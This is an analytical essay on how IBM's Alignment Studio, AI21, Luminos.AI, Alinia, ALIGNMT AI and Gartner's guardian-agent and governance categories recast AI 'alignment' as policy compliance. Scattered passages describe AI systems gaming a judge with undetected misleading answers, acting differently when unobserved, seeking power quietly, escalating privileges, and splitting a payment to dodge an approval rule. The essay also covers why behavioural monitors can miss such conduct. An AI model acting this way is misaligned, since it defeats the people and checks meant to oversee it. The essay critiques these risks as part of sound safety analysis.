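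The team's example is IBM's *Business Conduct Guidelines*, a rulebook for employees that covers matters such as reporting misconduct, sharing confidential information and using social media. The document had 46 pages, with about 11,500 words in 78 paragraphs, and contained 306 enforceable policies. Achintalwar and colleagues imagined a chatbot that IBM employees could ask about almost anything and that would follow those policies in every answer.

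### Turning 306 policies into training examples

The first part of the system, Framers, turns the document into examples for the model to learn from. Training on the raw text would teach a model the vocabulary of the guidelines, but Achintalwar and colleagues thought it would not teach the policies, so they planned two kinds of example.

An instruction example pairs a task with a good response. The researchers first built examples from the guidelines' paragraphs and their topics, questions and answers, and highlighted boxes. These covered only two kinds of task, summarising and answering questions, so the researchers used other language models to generate 100,000 synthetic examples. They kept about 76,000 for training after removing malformed ones and setting a small fraction aside for testing. This left an average of about 250 examples per policy, though some policies may have had far fewer.

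A scenario example describes a situation that complies with a policy, violates it or is ambiguous. One policy makes employees responsible for protecting IBM's confidential information. In the researchers' compliant scenario for this policy, a good friend asks Asha about a deal that IBM is involved in, and Asha politely declines to answer because she knows the deal is confidential. In a matching violation, Asha might tell the friend everything. An ambiguous version might not mention whether IBM had already announced the deal, and the model should then ask for more information instead of guessing.

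Asha is a person, and the guidelines are rules for people. A model that learns from this example that Asha did the right thing might still reveal the deal if the friend asked it directly.

Achintalwar and colleagues admitted that synthetic data gave them "no assurances as to the coverage of the dataset", and therefore none about the trained model's overall reliability. To address this, they proposed an ontology, a structured map of the things in a domain and how they relate. For example, the guidelines forbid employees to work for a competitor, but a model also needs to know what counts as a competitor. The researchers would build the map from the guidelines and public databases such as Wikidata, use it to prompt new scenarios, and check that every term and relation appears at least once in the training data.

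This check would catch a dataset that never mentioned suppliers, but not one that mentioned suppliers, gifts and government officials separately and never a supplier giving a gift to an official. The 306 policies form 46,665 possible pairs. Most will never matter, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

Combinations of rules cause errors in practice. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 labelled cases from working chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. Chatbots made errors about three times as often in those cases. They then wrote 900 test requests for 30 invented companies. In one illustration, a customer with diabetes asks a chatbot about lunch. The chatbot may describe products but may not give personal medical advice, so it should describe the meals and leave out the advice. Five models failed only 2–4% of requests when each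 policy came up alone, but 16–49% when the same policies applied together. Longer requests were hardly more likely to fail than shorter ones, so length doesn't seem to explain the gap.

These models had the policies in their prompts but had not been trained on them, so the study doesn't measure how well IBM's method works. But it suggests that a company needs more than a good set of examples for each rule.

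### Training and auditing the model

The second part, Instructors, trains the model. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Instructors can also use reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model to score answers on each value in the document. To settle conflicts between values during training, the deployer can state how much each one matters, or the system can infer this from the context.

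The third part, Auditors, tests the result, first on a small set of chosen cases and then by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. The testers put each prompt to both the trained model and an untrained one. If only the trained model follows the policy, the training helped. If both follow it, the prompt was too easy to be very informative, and if both fail, the trained model needs more or better data. Sometimes the untrained model gives the better answer, which suggests that poor examples or conflicting values have made the trained model less helpful. Achintalwar and colleagues say that testing should continue for as long as people use the model.

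IBM's researchers compare the whole Alignment Studio system to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and corrects any difference from the setting. The comparison is apt, but a thermostat measures the same quantity its owner sets, while auditors can measure compliance only on the prompts somebody has thought to try.

### Three prompts and no scores

For their demonstration, Achintalwar and colleagues trained one of IBM's Granite models on the instruction examples. They let both this model and the original look up passages in the guidelines, which made the comparison fairer. They described the models' responses to three prompts: one about buying software, one about volunteering as an open-source developer, and one from an employee whose brother has an AI startup.

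An employee asked what inside information about IBM's new venture fund they could send their brother. The untrained model defined inside information but didn't answer the question. The trained model's answer began with "None", a clear improvement.

The volunteering example is less convincing. The employee wanted a plan for dividing their time between IBM and open-source work, and asked what to be careful about. The untrained model warned that too much open-source work could affect their performance at IBM. The trained model told them to consult IBM's Open Source Participation Guidelines and follow them. Achintalwar and colleagues preferred this answer because it was faithful to the policy, but it doesn't help the employee plan their time.

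The researchers didn't report any scores showing how often the trained model followed the 306 policies, how it did on the examples they had set aside, or whether it lost any other abilities. They trained it only by supervised fine-tuning on instruction examples, so the demonstration didn't test scenarios like Asha's or the method for settling conflicts. Each prompt was also a single question. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), which tested models on 300 business policies, reports that they followed the policies substantially less well over several turns of conversation.

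Six of the IBM researchers published a more quantitative test that August in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024). The team used the same guidelines to generate 123,000 instruction examples and 164,000 scenario examples. Each scenario example now contained a question, an answer faithful to the guidelines and one that contradicted them. The team trained a small Mistral model on the instruction examples, then trained it further to prefer the faithful answers.

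Another AI model judged pairs of answers from the different versions. The fully trained model won 61.5% of its comparisons on average, and the version without the scenario training won 60.3%, so the scenarios added little. A model trained on the raw text and given a relevant passage won 52.4%. Giving the fully trained model a relevant passage cut its win rate to 39%, and the problem persisted even when the researchers made sure the passage was the right one. They suspect that the supplied text conflicted with what the model had learned. If so, a company that changed a rule might not be able to update its model just by supplying the new wording.

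No people judged the answers, and an AI model wrote both the test questions and the reference answers from the guidelines. The results therefore largely measure agreement with that model's interpretation of IBM's rules.

Padhi and colleagues trained another copy on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When asked for an impression of Donald Trump, it replied that it couldn't do impressions, though the original model had produced one. Nothing in the Declaration forbids impressions, and it protects freedom of expression. Training on a document can evidently change a model in ways the document doesn't require.

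### Why let the deployer choose?

Achintalwar and colleagues don't set out their case for customised alignment as a formal argument, and they leave the second premise mostly implicit, but it amounts to this:

1. No universal set of values covers every context.
2. Deployers know their own context.
3. So deployers should be able to set the standard for their models.

They support the first premise with examples. A medical chatbot shouldn't treat the names of body parts as profanity, and a system that handles complaints has to keep working when customers swear. A grocer may want its chatbot to avoid mentioning poisonous foods. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect core socialist values. In a footnote, the researchers add that they may not agree with all of these uses, and that their own values aren't universal.

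The premise is true, but some values could still apply everywhere. Alignment Studio itself keeps the developer's general safety training and adds a deployer's rules to it.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found evidence, in *Compass*, that general training doesn't make models follow local rules. They wrote policies for eight invented organisations and put them in the prompts of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models handled more than 95% of straightforward permitted requests correctly, but refused only 13–40% of plainly forbidden ones. The newer models that Liu and colleagues tested did far better on single policies, although the two teams scored answers differently. At least part of the problem deployers had in 2025 may therefore already be gone.

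The second premise is also plausible, because a bank knows things about its customers that a model developer doesn't. But some of that knowledge is in undocumented staff habits, and a company may not know how its staff make decisions.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested how closely the weight language models give each fact of a case matches the weight an organisation has given it in the past. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each fact counted in the organisation's decisions, did the same for the language model's, and compared the two sets of weights. A similarity of 1 means the weights match in proportion, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they tend to point in opposite directions.

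The researchers first used 1,000 European Court of Human Rights rulings on the right to a fair trial. Ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. When the researchers described the court's weights to the models, the lowest scorer's result rose to about 0.70. So making an organisation's unwritten practice explicit can work well.

It worked badly for consumer credit decisions in an old German dataset. Even after Weller and Barkett described the weights, none of the five models scored above 0.21. The target was also questionable, because the past decisions gave an applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as their housing. A model that matched those decisions perfectly might have reproduced discrimination.

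This is partly a point in IBM's favour, because Alignment Studio uses a document that an organisation has deliberated on and adopted, and that document may well be fairer than what its staff have been doing. But the standard then rests only on what the deployer was willing and able to write down, rather than on everything it knows about its context.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if knowing a context gives a company authority over the other people in it. Achintalwar and colleagues write that perhaps the biggest benefit of their method is making a model authentic to the values of "the model deployer and the community of end-users". They also call it a form of decolonisation, because it takes power from model providers and gives communities a say in what counts as civil behaviour.

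But the rules come from the deployer, not its users. Testers can record which answers they prefer, but the system has no step for asking end-users what the rules should be. In IBM's example the users are employees, who have to follow the guidelines and mostly had little part in writing them. Customers may have even less say. Choi and colleagues' invented carmaker forbids its chatbot to discuss quality complaints or proceedings under US lemon laws, which protect buyers of defective cars. A chatbot aligned with this policy would refuse to help some of the customers who most needed it.

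The argument is much stronger when a community writes its own rules, as a patients' group might for a chatbot that only its members use. It also works for a company's choices about tone or subject matter, where little is at stake for anyone else. In other cases, it is a better argument for letting deployers add to a standard than for letting them set one alone.

Achintalwar and colleagues quote a better argument from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Lazar argues that controlling a model's behaviour is partly a way of governing its users, and that such power is illegitimate on its face if it depends on trade-offs that a model makes and nobody can inspect. A written policy is easier to inspect than a set of contractors' ratings. IBM publishes its guidelines, so its employees can at least check whether the chatbot describes the guidelines correctly. People can object more easily to a rule they can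 read, even though reading it gives them no say in it.

### AI21's sixty rules

AI21, which develops the Jamba language models, got a similar idea from its customers. According to AI21's *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI*, many of them had pointed to their employee codes of conduct and asked for a model that adopted the same principles. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that some buyers wanted policy compliance without vendors having to persuade them.

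AI21 wrote its own default code by turning four of the five AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, into 60 rules, each an instruction to reject some kind of request. It kept the fifth principle, accountability, as a duty for the company and its staff. AI21 trains its model to follow this code. Customers can then change the rules for a particular application through a system message, a set of instructions sent to the model with every request, or pay for further training. IBM's method would instead train the model on the deployer's own document from the start.

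AI21 also reported a much larger test of its models in *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, a December 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site. The safety company Haize Labs wrote 1,000 attack prompts for each rule, and an AI judge scored the answers to all 60,000 prompts from 1 (strong compliance) to 10 (extreme violation).

| | Target average | Jamba 1.5 Large | Jamba 1.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
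| After training | 6.000 | 5.906 | 5.449 |
| With the system message added | 5.000 | 5.062 | 5.070 |

These figures are hard to interpret. An average of 5 could mean that nearly every answer was mediocre, or that half were excellent and half were terrible. AI21 says it accepted somewhat riskier scores in some cases to protect the model's general abilities. The post on the OECD site describes repeating the process until no response scored above 5, which would make an average above 5 impossible.

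AI21's rules also include two subjects that alignment researchers worry about. The model must reject requests for content that may suggest "a desire for control or power", or that humans shouldn't be in control. Ngo and colleagues were worried about systems that seek power, but AI21's rules cover only what a model writes. They are sensible rules for a customer service chatbot, since few companies want theirs to tell customers that it wants power. But a model that sought power without writing about it could score as well as one that didn't seek power.

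### What became of the prototype

IBM doesn't appear to have released Alignment Studio as a product. A magazine published the paper on it in September 2024. In a later IBM article, *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents?*, Gomstyn and Jonker still described Alignment Studio as an approach that researchers had "proposed" and that "would" align models. They also promoted a new feature of Granite Guardian, a family of guardrail models that IBM had already released. According to the paper *Granite Guardian*, these models can work with any language model.

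IBM's other governance products also mostly work from outside the model. Gawas and Pahwa announced tools for evaluating models and adding guardrails in *IBM watsonx.governance unveils new capabilities to drive AI adoption at scale*. IBM's overview of its responsible technology includes Granite Guardian and watsonx.governance, but not Alignment Studio. At an IBM event in June 2025, IBM executive Manish Goyal advised companies to filter and test a model's inputs and outputs so that they fit brand guidelines (IT Brew, 2025).

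Training remained part of InstructLab, a tool for customising models, which an IBM (2024) announcement that May called a set of "model alignment tools". InstructLab also relies on synthetic data, but it uses a separate IBM method called Large-scale Alignment for chatBots. By the following January, IBM (2025) was offering "alignment tuning" to fit a model to a company's needs, emphasising retaining knowledge accurately and cheaply. This is close to good performance in a company's own use case, which Ouyang and colleagues had distinguished from alignment.

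IBM hasn't explained why it didn't turn Alignment Studio into a product, but Achintalwar and colleagues named two likely obstacles. A deployer can train a model this way only if the model is open and the deployer can afford the training. A check that runs outside the model also works with a rented model, and it lets a company change its rules without retraining.

Outside checks also have drawbacks. When Choi and colleagues put a filter in front of GPT-5, the system refused 97% of plainly forbidden requests, up from 13%. But it answered only 37% of the permitted requests that looked forbidden, down from 97%. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the policies of seven industries and tested it on an eighth, telecoms. The model refused at least 60% of disguised forbidden requests, up from 0%, and still answered most permitted ones. One industry isn't much evidence, but the result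 suggests that IBM's researchers had good reason to try changing the model itself.

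## Luminos.AI and the "AI alignment platform"

Luminos.AI is an American company that sells software for testing whether other companies' AI systems comply with the law. In June 2024 its founders called this software an "AI alignment platform". In *What is an AI Alignment Platform?*, Burt, Schiller and Lorica (2024) defined an aligned system as one that conforms to laws, regulations and the values of the company using it. They wrote that they weren't "just referencing a model's performance objectives", and weren't speculating about artificial general intelligence or "abstract society-level values alignment".

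Their sentence touched on all three research meanings of alignment that Jha and colleagues later described. Performance objectives roughly correspond to task reliability, which they kept but considered insufficient. They set aside society-level values, which belong to social judiciousness, and fears about artificial general intelligence, which are largely fears of takeover, though laws against discrimination bring back some of society's values. They used "alignment" in a fourth sense, policy compliance, which covered the law as well as the company's own rules.

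### Software from a law firm

The founders' earlier work helps explain the definition. According to *Meet LuminosAI*, a profile by M13, one of the company's investors, Andrew Burt went from Yale Law School to the FBI's cyber division, where he was often "the only lawyer in a room full of data scientists". He then worked at Immuta, a data governance company that Mike Schiller had co-founded. In 2019 he left to start Luminos.Law, a law firm that dealt only with AI risk. He also contributed to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide that many companies use for AI governance.

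The law firm's clients couldn't afford all the advice they needed, so its lawyers and data scientists built software to do some of the work. The Lawyer Mag's *AI legal risk company spins off from DC law firm* explains that professional rules bar law firms from taking outside investment. Burt and Schiller therefore moved the software into a separate company. Schiller was its first chief executive. Burt now has that job and has sold the law firm.

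Lawyers advising a company look for what it could be sued or fined for, which often doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out that an AI system's decision can create liability if it is biased in effect, even without biased intent. Christiano defined alignment by what a system is trying to do, which a court may have little reason to consider when deciding whether a hiring tool discriminated.

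This approach leaves out harm that is legal, such as a chatbot wearing customers down without breaking any consumer law. Burt seems aware of the general problem. He said of legal thresholds for bias that "this is not the ceiling, it's the floor" in *Luminos AI wants to take on your AI management woes*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association.

### Three layers

Burt and colleagues begin with a problem with how companies divide responsibility for AI models. Data scientists make sure a model does what it should, because nobody deploys a model that performs badly. Responsibility for preventing what it shouldn't do is split among teams that each have their own tools. The chief privacy officer handles privacy, the chief information security officer handles security, and lawyers handle discrimination and copyright. Burt and colleagues report that customers typically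 waited two to six months for approval of a model, and in some cases more than a year.

Their platform has three layers:

- The workflow layer tells each team what to do, when to do it and how to document it. It approves some AI systems automatically and sends others to people for review.
- The analysis and validation layer runs the tests, both before release and while a system is in use.
- The reporting layer keeps a log of every test and writes a footnoted report in plain English.

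The second layer produces the "alignment scores". A chatbot writes far more than people can read, so Luminos uses its own AI systems to score every output. The customer gets a separate score for each legal or risk requirement every time a user interacts with the model.

Around the same time, Luminos was testing a prototype called Judicial AI, which shows how such scoring might work. The software sets out a "constitution" of standards that a model must meet and uses it to train an AI "judge". Gradient Flow's *Judicial AI* explains that the judge scores each output against specific provisions, which the customer and Luminos can draft together. Developers can also use the judge during training to push a model towards outputs that the judge rates as lawful.

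Customers could use the platform's measurements to fine-tune a model as well as to monitor it. But every score depends on how often Burt and colleagues' AI systems agree with a competent lawyer, and they give no figures for that.

They also write that the reporting layer "is what proves that alignment has been successfully implemented". A log can prove that tests took place and what the results were. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical understanding of why trust in a system is justified, and would probably not have accepted a log as a substitute.

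### Four scores of 0.99 and one of 0.60

Suppose the broadband company buys such a platform and scores its chatbot from 0 to 1 on five requirements. The requirements and scores here are invented.

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Don't reveal personal data | 0.99 |
| Don't defame anyone | 0.99 |
| Tell customers they are talking to an AI | 0.99 |
| Don't give legal advice | 0.99 |
| Don't mislead customers about cancelling | 0.60 |
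| **Average** | **0.912** |

The average is (4 × 0.99 + 0.60) ÷ 5 = 0.912. A manager who approves anything above 0.9 would approve this chatbot, even though it does badly at the one thing people visit a cancellation page for. Five scores of 0.912 would give the same average. If the company added five more requirements on which the chatbot scores 0.99, the average would rise to 0.951 without any change to the chatbot.

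Luminos promised separate scores, so this criticism applies to customers who combine them into one number. Combining them is tempting because a company that wants to automatically approve hundreds of systems needs a rule for turning many scores into one decision. Setting a minimum score for each requirement would be a better rule than taking an average.

The separate scores help the company see where to look, but they still need interpreting. If 0.60 is an average over many conversations, the chatbot might be slightly misleading in all of them or completely wrong in 40% of them. A score of 0.99 isn't always good either. If it means that one conversation in a hundred reveals personal data, a chatbot that has 10,000 conversations a day leaks personal data in 100 of them, and a lawyer may well worry about those leaks before the 0.60 score.

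None of these numbers shows what the chatbot is aiming at. One chatbot might score 0.60 because somebody gave it last year's contract terms. Another might get the same score because the company trained it on the share of customers who stay, and it learned that confusing answers keep them. The right documents would fix the first chatbot but probably not the second, which could find other ways to confuse customers.

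Suppose the company trains the second chatbot on the judge's scores until it reaches 0.99. The chatbot may have become honest, or it may have learned to give misleading answers that the judge fails to flag, much as the robot claw learned to look as if it were holding the ball. The new score can't show which happened, because it comes from the same judge the chatbot was trained to satisfy. Having lawyers read a sample of transcripts would help, at least with tricks that a lawyer would notice.

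### What Luminos can fairly claim

Burt and colleagues stated their redefinition openly, so a buyer who cares about artificial general intelligence knows to look elsewhere. Their definition is also easier to apply than one based on motives.

The coordination problem is also real, although most of the evidence here comes from a company that sells the solution. A privacy team, for example, may want to delete data about customers' ethnicity that the legal team needs to test for discrimination. LuminosAI's *Why Luminos* describes teams with different tools, standards and definitions of "done". Putting these teams on one platform won't resolve their disagreements, but somebody will probably notice the disagreements before release.

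The law is also a better standard than a company's own rulebook in one important way, because the company didn't write it. This partly answers the objection to IBM's Alignment Studio, where the deployer chose the rules and other people had to live with them. Researchers are also interested in law as a standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) divides alignment into the normative problem of which values an AI system should have and the technical problem of how to make the system act on them. The law is a respectable answer to much of the first. Luminos's tests help with the second, but they only measure whether a system acted on those values in the outputs they scored.

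The customer still has some control over the standard. LuminosAI's *Navigating the Global AI Regulatory Storm* tells customers they can switch jurisdictions on and off, and exclude rules "that are not relevant to your business footprint". A company with no business in California can reasonably leave out that state's rules. But relevance is often a matter of judgement, and the company that would have to obey a rule is the one that decides whether it is relevant.

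Luminos also calls its scores auditable. LuminosAI's *The Luminos Platform* explains that the software timestamps each test result and ties it to the versions of the model and the test. An auditor could learn a lot from these records but couldn't use them to audit a model's motives.

Outsiders don't necessarily get to see the records. Burt and colleagues wrote that customers had used the reports to demonstrate compliance and "even stave off lawsuits when needed". They didn't name a customer or describe a case. The claim is plausible, because a record of careful testing could persuade a claimant that a company took reasonable care. But according to LuminosAI's *AI Governance, AI Evaluations & AI Risk Management*, customers can also put any test under attorney-client privilege, which generally lets a company keep communications with its lawyers out of court.

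A decent argument for this option is that a company may test more honestly if a bad result won't immediately become evidence against it. The option also means that a regulator or claimant who sees a good report can't rule out a worse one.

### Alinia and ALIGNMT AI

Luminos wasn't the first to sell an alignment platform. Earlier that month, Alinia AI, a startup in Barcelona, announced $2.4 million in funding for its "Alinia Alignment Platform". Alinia's chief executive, Ariadna Font Llitjós, said the company used "a process known as Alignment" to make AI systems adhere to expected behaviours, policies and regulatory requirements. Tech.eu's *Alinia AI raises $2.4M for safe deployment of generative AI* (2024) quotes an investor who said the founders were well suited to tackle "the alignment problem in the generative AI space".

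Alinia's product was much like Luminos's, with evaluation, monitoring and documentation in one place. But while Luminos told readers which problem it wasn't solving, Font Llitjós presented policy compliance as the existing meaning of "alignment". An investor who had heard of "the alignment problem" could easily have believed it meant policy compliance.

By its next funding round, Alinia had dropped "alignment" from the product's name. Capital Riesgo's *Mouro Capital leads a $7.5M funding round in Alinia AI* describes an "AI Compliance Platform" and guardrails for banks and other regulated companies. One guardrail is for investment advice, which EU rules define in some detail. Alinia still promises to keep AI systems "aligned, auditable, and safe".

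ALIGNMT AI has kept a shortened form of "alignment" in its name. WPI's *This Technology Is Only as Creative as We Are* introduces the company's founder, Andreea Bodnari, who formerly led healthcare AI products at Google Cloud and UnitedHealth Group. The company started with hospitals and health insurers. In its listing on Microsoft's software marketplace, it now also addresses drug companies and banks, and calls its product a "governance and compliance control plane". The product handles approvals, tests for bias, scores risks by severity and writes audit reports. Apart from the company's name, the listing doesn't mention alignment.

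Luminos.AI mainly promises to save time. According to the listing, the product cuts approval of a new use of AI from three months to three days. In HIT Consultant (2025), Krish Ramadurai of the venture capital firm AIX Ventures reports seeing healthcare providers halve the time they spend preparing for compliance. Neither figure comes with a supporting study, and neither would show whether the approved systems were any safer.

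### LuminosAI in 2026

Luminos, which now spells its name LuminosAI, launched a product called Lighthouse on 24 February 2026. It tests generative AI and agents (AI systems that take actions as well as write text). In its press release, LuminosAI (2026) called itself "the leading AI governance platform focused on legal risk". Lawyers write a constitution for the customer's system, and Lighthouse tests the system against each rule in it and reports the results in a document that looks like a legal memo.

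Burt (2026) claimed in *The Future of AI Governance Is Here* that Lighthouse can measure compliance with anything a person can tell an AI system to do or not to do. "Behave the same way when nobody is checking" is a clear instruction, close to what researchers mean by alignment. Lighthouse can't measure compliance with this instruction directly, because any behaviour it scores is being checked. Comparing a system's answers in tests with its answers to real customers would give some evidence, provided the system had not detected that both would be scored.

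LuminosAI's *Monitors*, which describes the company's tool for testing systems already in use, lists six kinds of risk: poor disclosure, bias, demeaning content, mishandled personal information, professional advice without disclaimers, and defamation. A system could avoid all six while pursuing a goal its owner would hate. The company also offers tests for "privilege escalation", in which an AI agent gains access that nobody gave it. This is closer to MIRI's old worry about machines that acquire resources, and a test could catch it if the agent's actions are logged.

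A sample result on the company's website avoids the problem with averages. It shows a hiring model with no violations in 847 tests under US employment discrimination rules, none in 312 under EU data protection law, and two findings under the EU's AI Act that go to a person for review. But the company says it mainly measures its success by "Time to Approval", and it approves low-risk systems automatically. A vendor that judges itself by approval speed has some reason to find fewer problems, though complaints from customers who were later sued would presumably discourage this.

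LuminosAI kept changing its pitch during the year. In June its platform page offered "Legal evals for every AI system" (evals are tests), but by September it had dropped "legal" from the headline. The reference guide that LuminosAI reviewed in June uses the word "alignment" for a competitor, contrasting LuminosAI's tests for specific legal liabilities with the "general policy alignment" it attributes to the governance vendor Credo AI.

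By November, LuminosAI advertised "No code QA for your AI" on a home page that didn't mention alignment. The software reads the inputs and outputs that a customer's system already logs. It doesn't access the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a system fails a test, the customer gets a suggested fix, such as adding the refund policy to a chatbot's instructions.

The company may have dropped the word because its buyers didn't need it. Burt told M13 that some customers were interested at the "let's not get sued" level. On its home page, the company now promises to make sure a customer's AI "does what you want it to", which is close to how Kahn explained the alignment problem to Fortune's readers in 2022.

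## Gartner's product categories and what buyers are told to expect

Gartner, like Forrester, sells research and advice to business executives. It sorts products into markets, defines each market, and lists the features a product needs to belong to it. In June 2026, Gartner counted more than 100 vendors marketing AI governance capabilities, according to Holistic AI, one of those vendors. In a Gartner report on software that supervises AI agents, the required features reportedly include "agent alignment". Another report defines the market for AI governance platforms by compliance, without using the word "alignment".

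### From a definition to a purchase

Gartner publishes a Market Guide when a market is still new. The guide describes the market and gives examples of vendors, but doesn't rate them. Once a market has settled somewhat, Gartner may publish a Magic Quadrant, a chart that places vendors by their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. For AI governance platforms, it also published a companion report, Critical Capabilities, that scores the products feature by feature.

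The definitions in these reports affect where products are listed on Peer Insights, Gartner's customer review site, which groups products by market. Under Gartner's listing rules, a product without the features in a Market Guide or Magic Quadrant definition doesn't qualify for that market, though Gartner may list it under "Other".

Vendors then pass Gartner's definitions on to buyers, so a buyer may first read a definition on the website of a company that meets it. Credo AI offers the Magic Quadrant for free, next to an invitation to book a demonstration, and advertises the report's "market definition". Holistic AI recommends the two reports to anyone "building the internal case for an AI governance platform".

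The last step is the tender document, in which a buyer tells vendors what it requires. *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, an unsigned page in a wiki on AI security, says that tenders routinely refer to Market Guides, but gives no example. The claim is plausible, because someone who has to write a list of requirements and already has a well-known firm's list of mandatory features will probably start there. Gartner warns, however, that its reports are opinions rather than statements of fact, and that it doesn't advise buyers to pick only the highest-rated vendors.

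Gartner also advises sellers. *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the chief executives of technology companies, reports that these executives rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities. Lee advises them to build guardrails anyway to "shorten product sales cycles by removing friction for buyers", though guardrails may well make the products safer too.

### "Agent alignment" as a product feature

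Gartner calls an AI product that supervises other AI agents a guardian agent. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) described such products as redirecting or blocking actions "to align with predefined agent goals". Some would review what AI systems write, some would track what agents do, and some would change or block an agent's actions as it worked. The threats Gartner listed for them to address included unintended behaviour "due to internal flaws", which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. Gartner's explainer for buyers, *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, promises a later phase in which guardian agents "detect and shut down rogue AI".

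The first Market Guide for Guardian Agents followed in February 2026. According to an article by the vendor Orchid Security in The Hacker News, the guide requires features in three areas: seeing what agents do, continuously assessing them, and inspecting and enforcing at runtime. The third is meant to make agents' actions and outputs "match defined intentions, goals, and governance policies".

*Guardian Agent*, another page in the wiki, gives almost the same description to a single mandatory feature within that area, which it calls "Agent alignment". The description is fairly reliable because Orchid quotes it from the guide. The name and mandatory status are less certain because the wiki's feature list differs from other accounts. Orchid counts nine detailed features, while the wiki lists eight. *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), a blog post by the vendor DTEX, calls anomaly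 detection a "common" feature, while the wiki lists it as mandatory.

Whatever its exact label, the feature covers more than policy compliance. For example, a company that requires a manager to approve any payment above £10,000 might ask an agent to clear a backlog of supplier invoices. If the agent pays a £30,000 invoice in four instalments of £7,500, it follows the policy and shortens the backlog, but it defeats the purpose of the rule, which is to have a person look at large payments. Unlike a simple payment limit, a guardian agent that compared actions with the company's intentions could catch this.

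But it could catch this only if somebody had defined the intention. Christiano's standard was what the operator wants, written down or not. In Gartner's description, intentions and goals count once they are "defined", and then they begin to look a lot like policies. A good AI judge might infer an unwritten purpose from a written rule, as a sensible employee would, but the result would then depend on the judge's idea of what the company meant.

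Comparing actions with intentions also has a limit, which Gartner fellow Leigh McMullen described in a talk in Sydney. Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are one prompt away from ransomware* reports his example of asking an agent to find files that nobody had touched for six months, upload them to the cloud and encrypt the local copies. This is ordinary archiving, but it is also how ransomware works (an attacker encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them). "You're not going to be able to tell them apart behaviourally," McMullen said. He was concerned about attackers who talk an agent into something harmful, but a comparison of actions will also miss an agent that has learned a bad goal by itself, as long as it acts like a well-behaved one.

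According to Holistic AI, the Market Guide warns that AI agents "simply can't be trusted to follow instructions as intended". An alignment researcher might agree, and would probably then ask how to train agents that can be trusted. Gartner instead tells companies to buy guardian agents, which they will need "to enforce their own specific acceptable use policies". This is reasonable advice for a company that rents its models and can't retrain them, although by Christiano's definition guardian agents provide containment rather than alignment.

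A guardian agent may itself be an AI model, so the same warning should apply to it. Gartner tells buyers to "Guard the Guardians themselves". The wiki lists five controls from the guide: limited access rights, filters on inputs and outputs, restrictions on what the guardian may do, continuous observation, and logs. All five are external checks that would limit the damage a bad guardian could do, but they wouldn't show whether a guardian was good.

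Vendors have narrowed Gartner's use of "alignment" in ways that suit their products. According to the guide's summary, guardian agents help ensure "agent actions align with goals and boundaries". Bigeye's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) changes this to "enterprise goals, policies, and risk boundaries". The question in Apiiro's *Gartner Report on Guardian Agents Signals…* is how companies can get AI systems to act "in alignment with security policy", which omits the goals. These edits are small, and the guide already included an organisation's policies.

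The guide also has a group of vendors called "business alignment and outcome optimizers". According to the wiki, it is the smallest of six groups, with three companies. Judging by the name, they sell something like task reliability, so the same Gartner report may use "alignment" both for obeying a company's rules and for producing the results the company wants.

### Thirteen capabilities

Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms in June 2026. Trustible (2026), a vendor that received an honourable mention, quotes Gartner's definition of these platforms as tools designed to "ensure organizations comply with" their responsible AI practices and policies, regulations, and risk management frameworks. The definition is about the organisation's compliance, which is sensible for a product that mostly serves compliance officers, and does not cover what an AI system is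 trying to do.

Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* has an earlier version, from November 2025, that worked the same way. It gives a definition and eight mandatory features. "Alignment" appears only once among those features, in "use case alignment", which is one of a list of runtime checks. The phrase presumably means that people are using a system for the purpose the company approved.

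Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) lists the 13 capabilities on which Gartner scored 13 vendors. Eight closely match the features Gartner described in some detail in November. The other five are new: risk scoring, usage reporting, value tracking, user experience and ease of implementation. The table's right-hand column is a judgement based on the capabilities' names and those earlier descriptions.

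| Capability | What it mainly deals with | Does it concern the model's own tendencies? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Discovery and Registry | Finding and listing the AI a company uses | No |
| Compliance Risk Management | Laws, standards and known risks | Partly, through risks such as bias and poor robustness |
| Policy Management and Enforcement | Rules, and checks while a system runs | Only when they show in what the system does |
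| Dynamic Risk Scoring | Risk ratings that change over time | Possibly, depending on what goes into the score |
| Evidence Collection | Assessments and test results | Possibly, if someone has tested for them |
| Interoperability | Connections to other software | No |
| Workflow and Approvals | Who signs off what | No |
| Audit Trail | Records of actions | No |
| AI Usage Reporting | Who uses which AI | No |
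| Data Usage Mapping | Where data comes from and goes | No |
| AI Value Tracking | Business benefit | No |
| Business-Friendly User Experience | The people using the platform | No |
| Ease of Implementation | Installing the platform | No |

None of the 13 explicitly covers a model's tendencies. A few could hold information about those tendencies if a customer or another supplier produced it. For example, the November description of evidence collection includes test results on bias and security, and a platform could presumably store results from a goal misgeneralization test there too. But a vendor doesn't seem to need such a test to score well. Holistic AI reports that it received the highest score for the "AI Risk and Compliance" use case, 3.90 out of 5, and the highest for discovering and registering AI systems.

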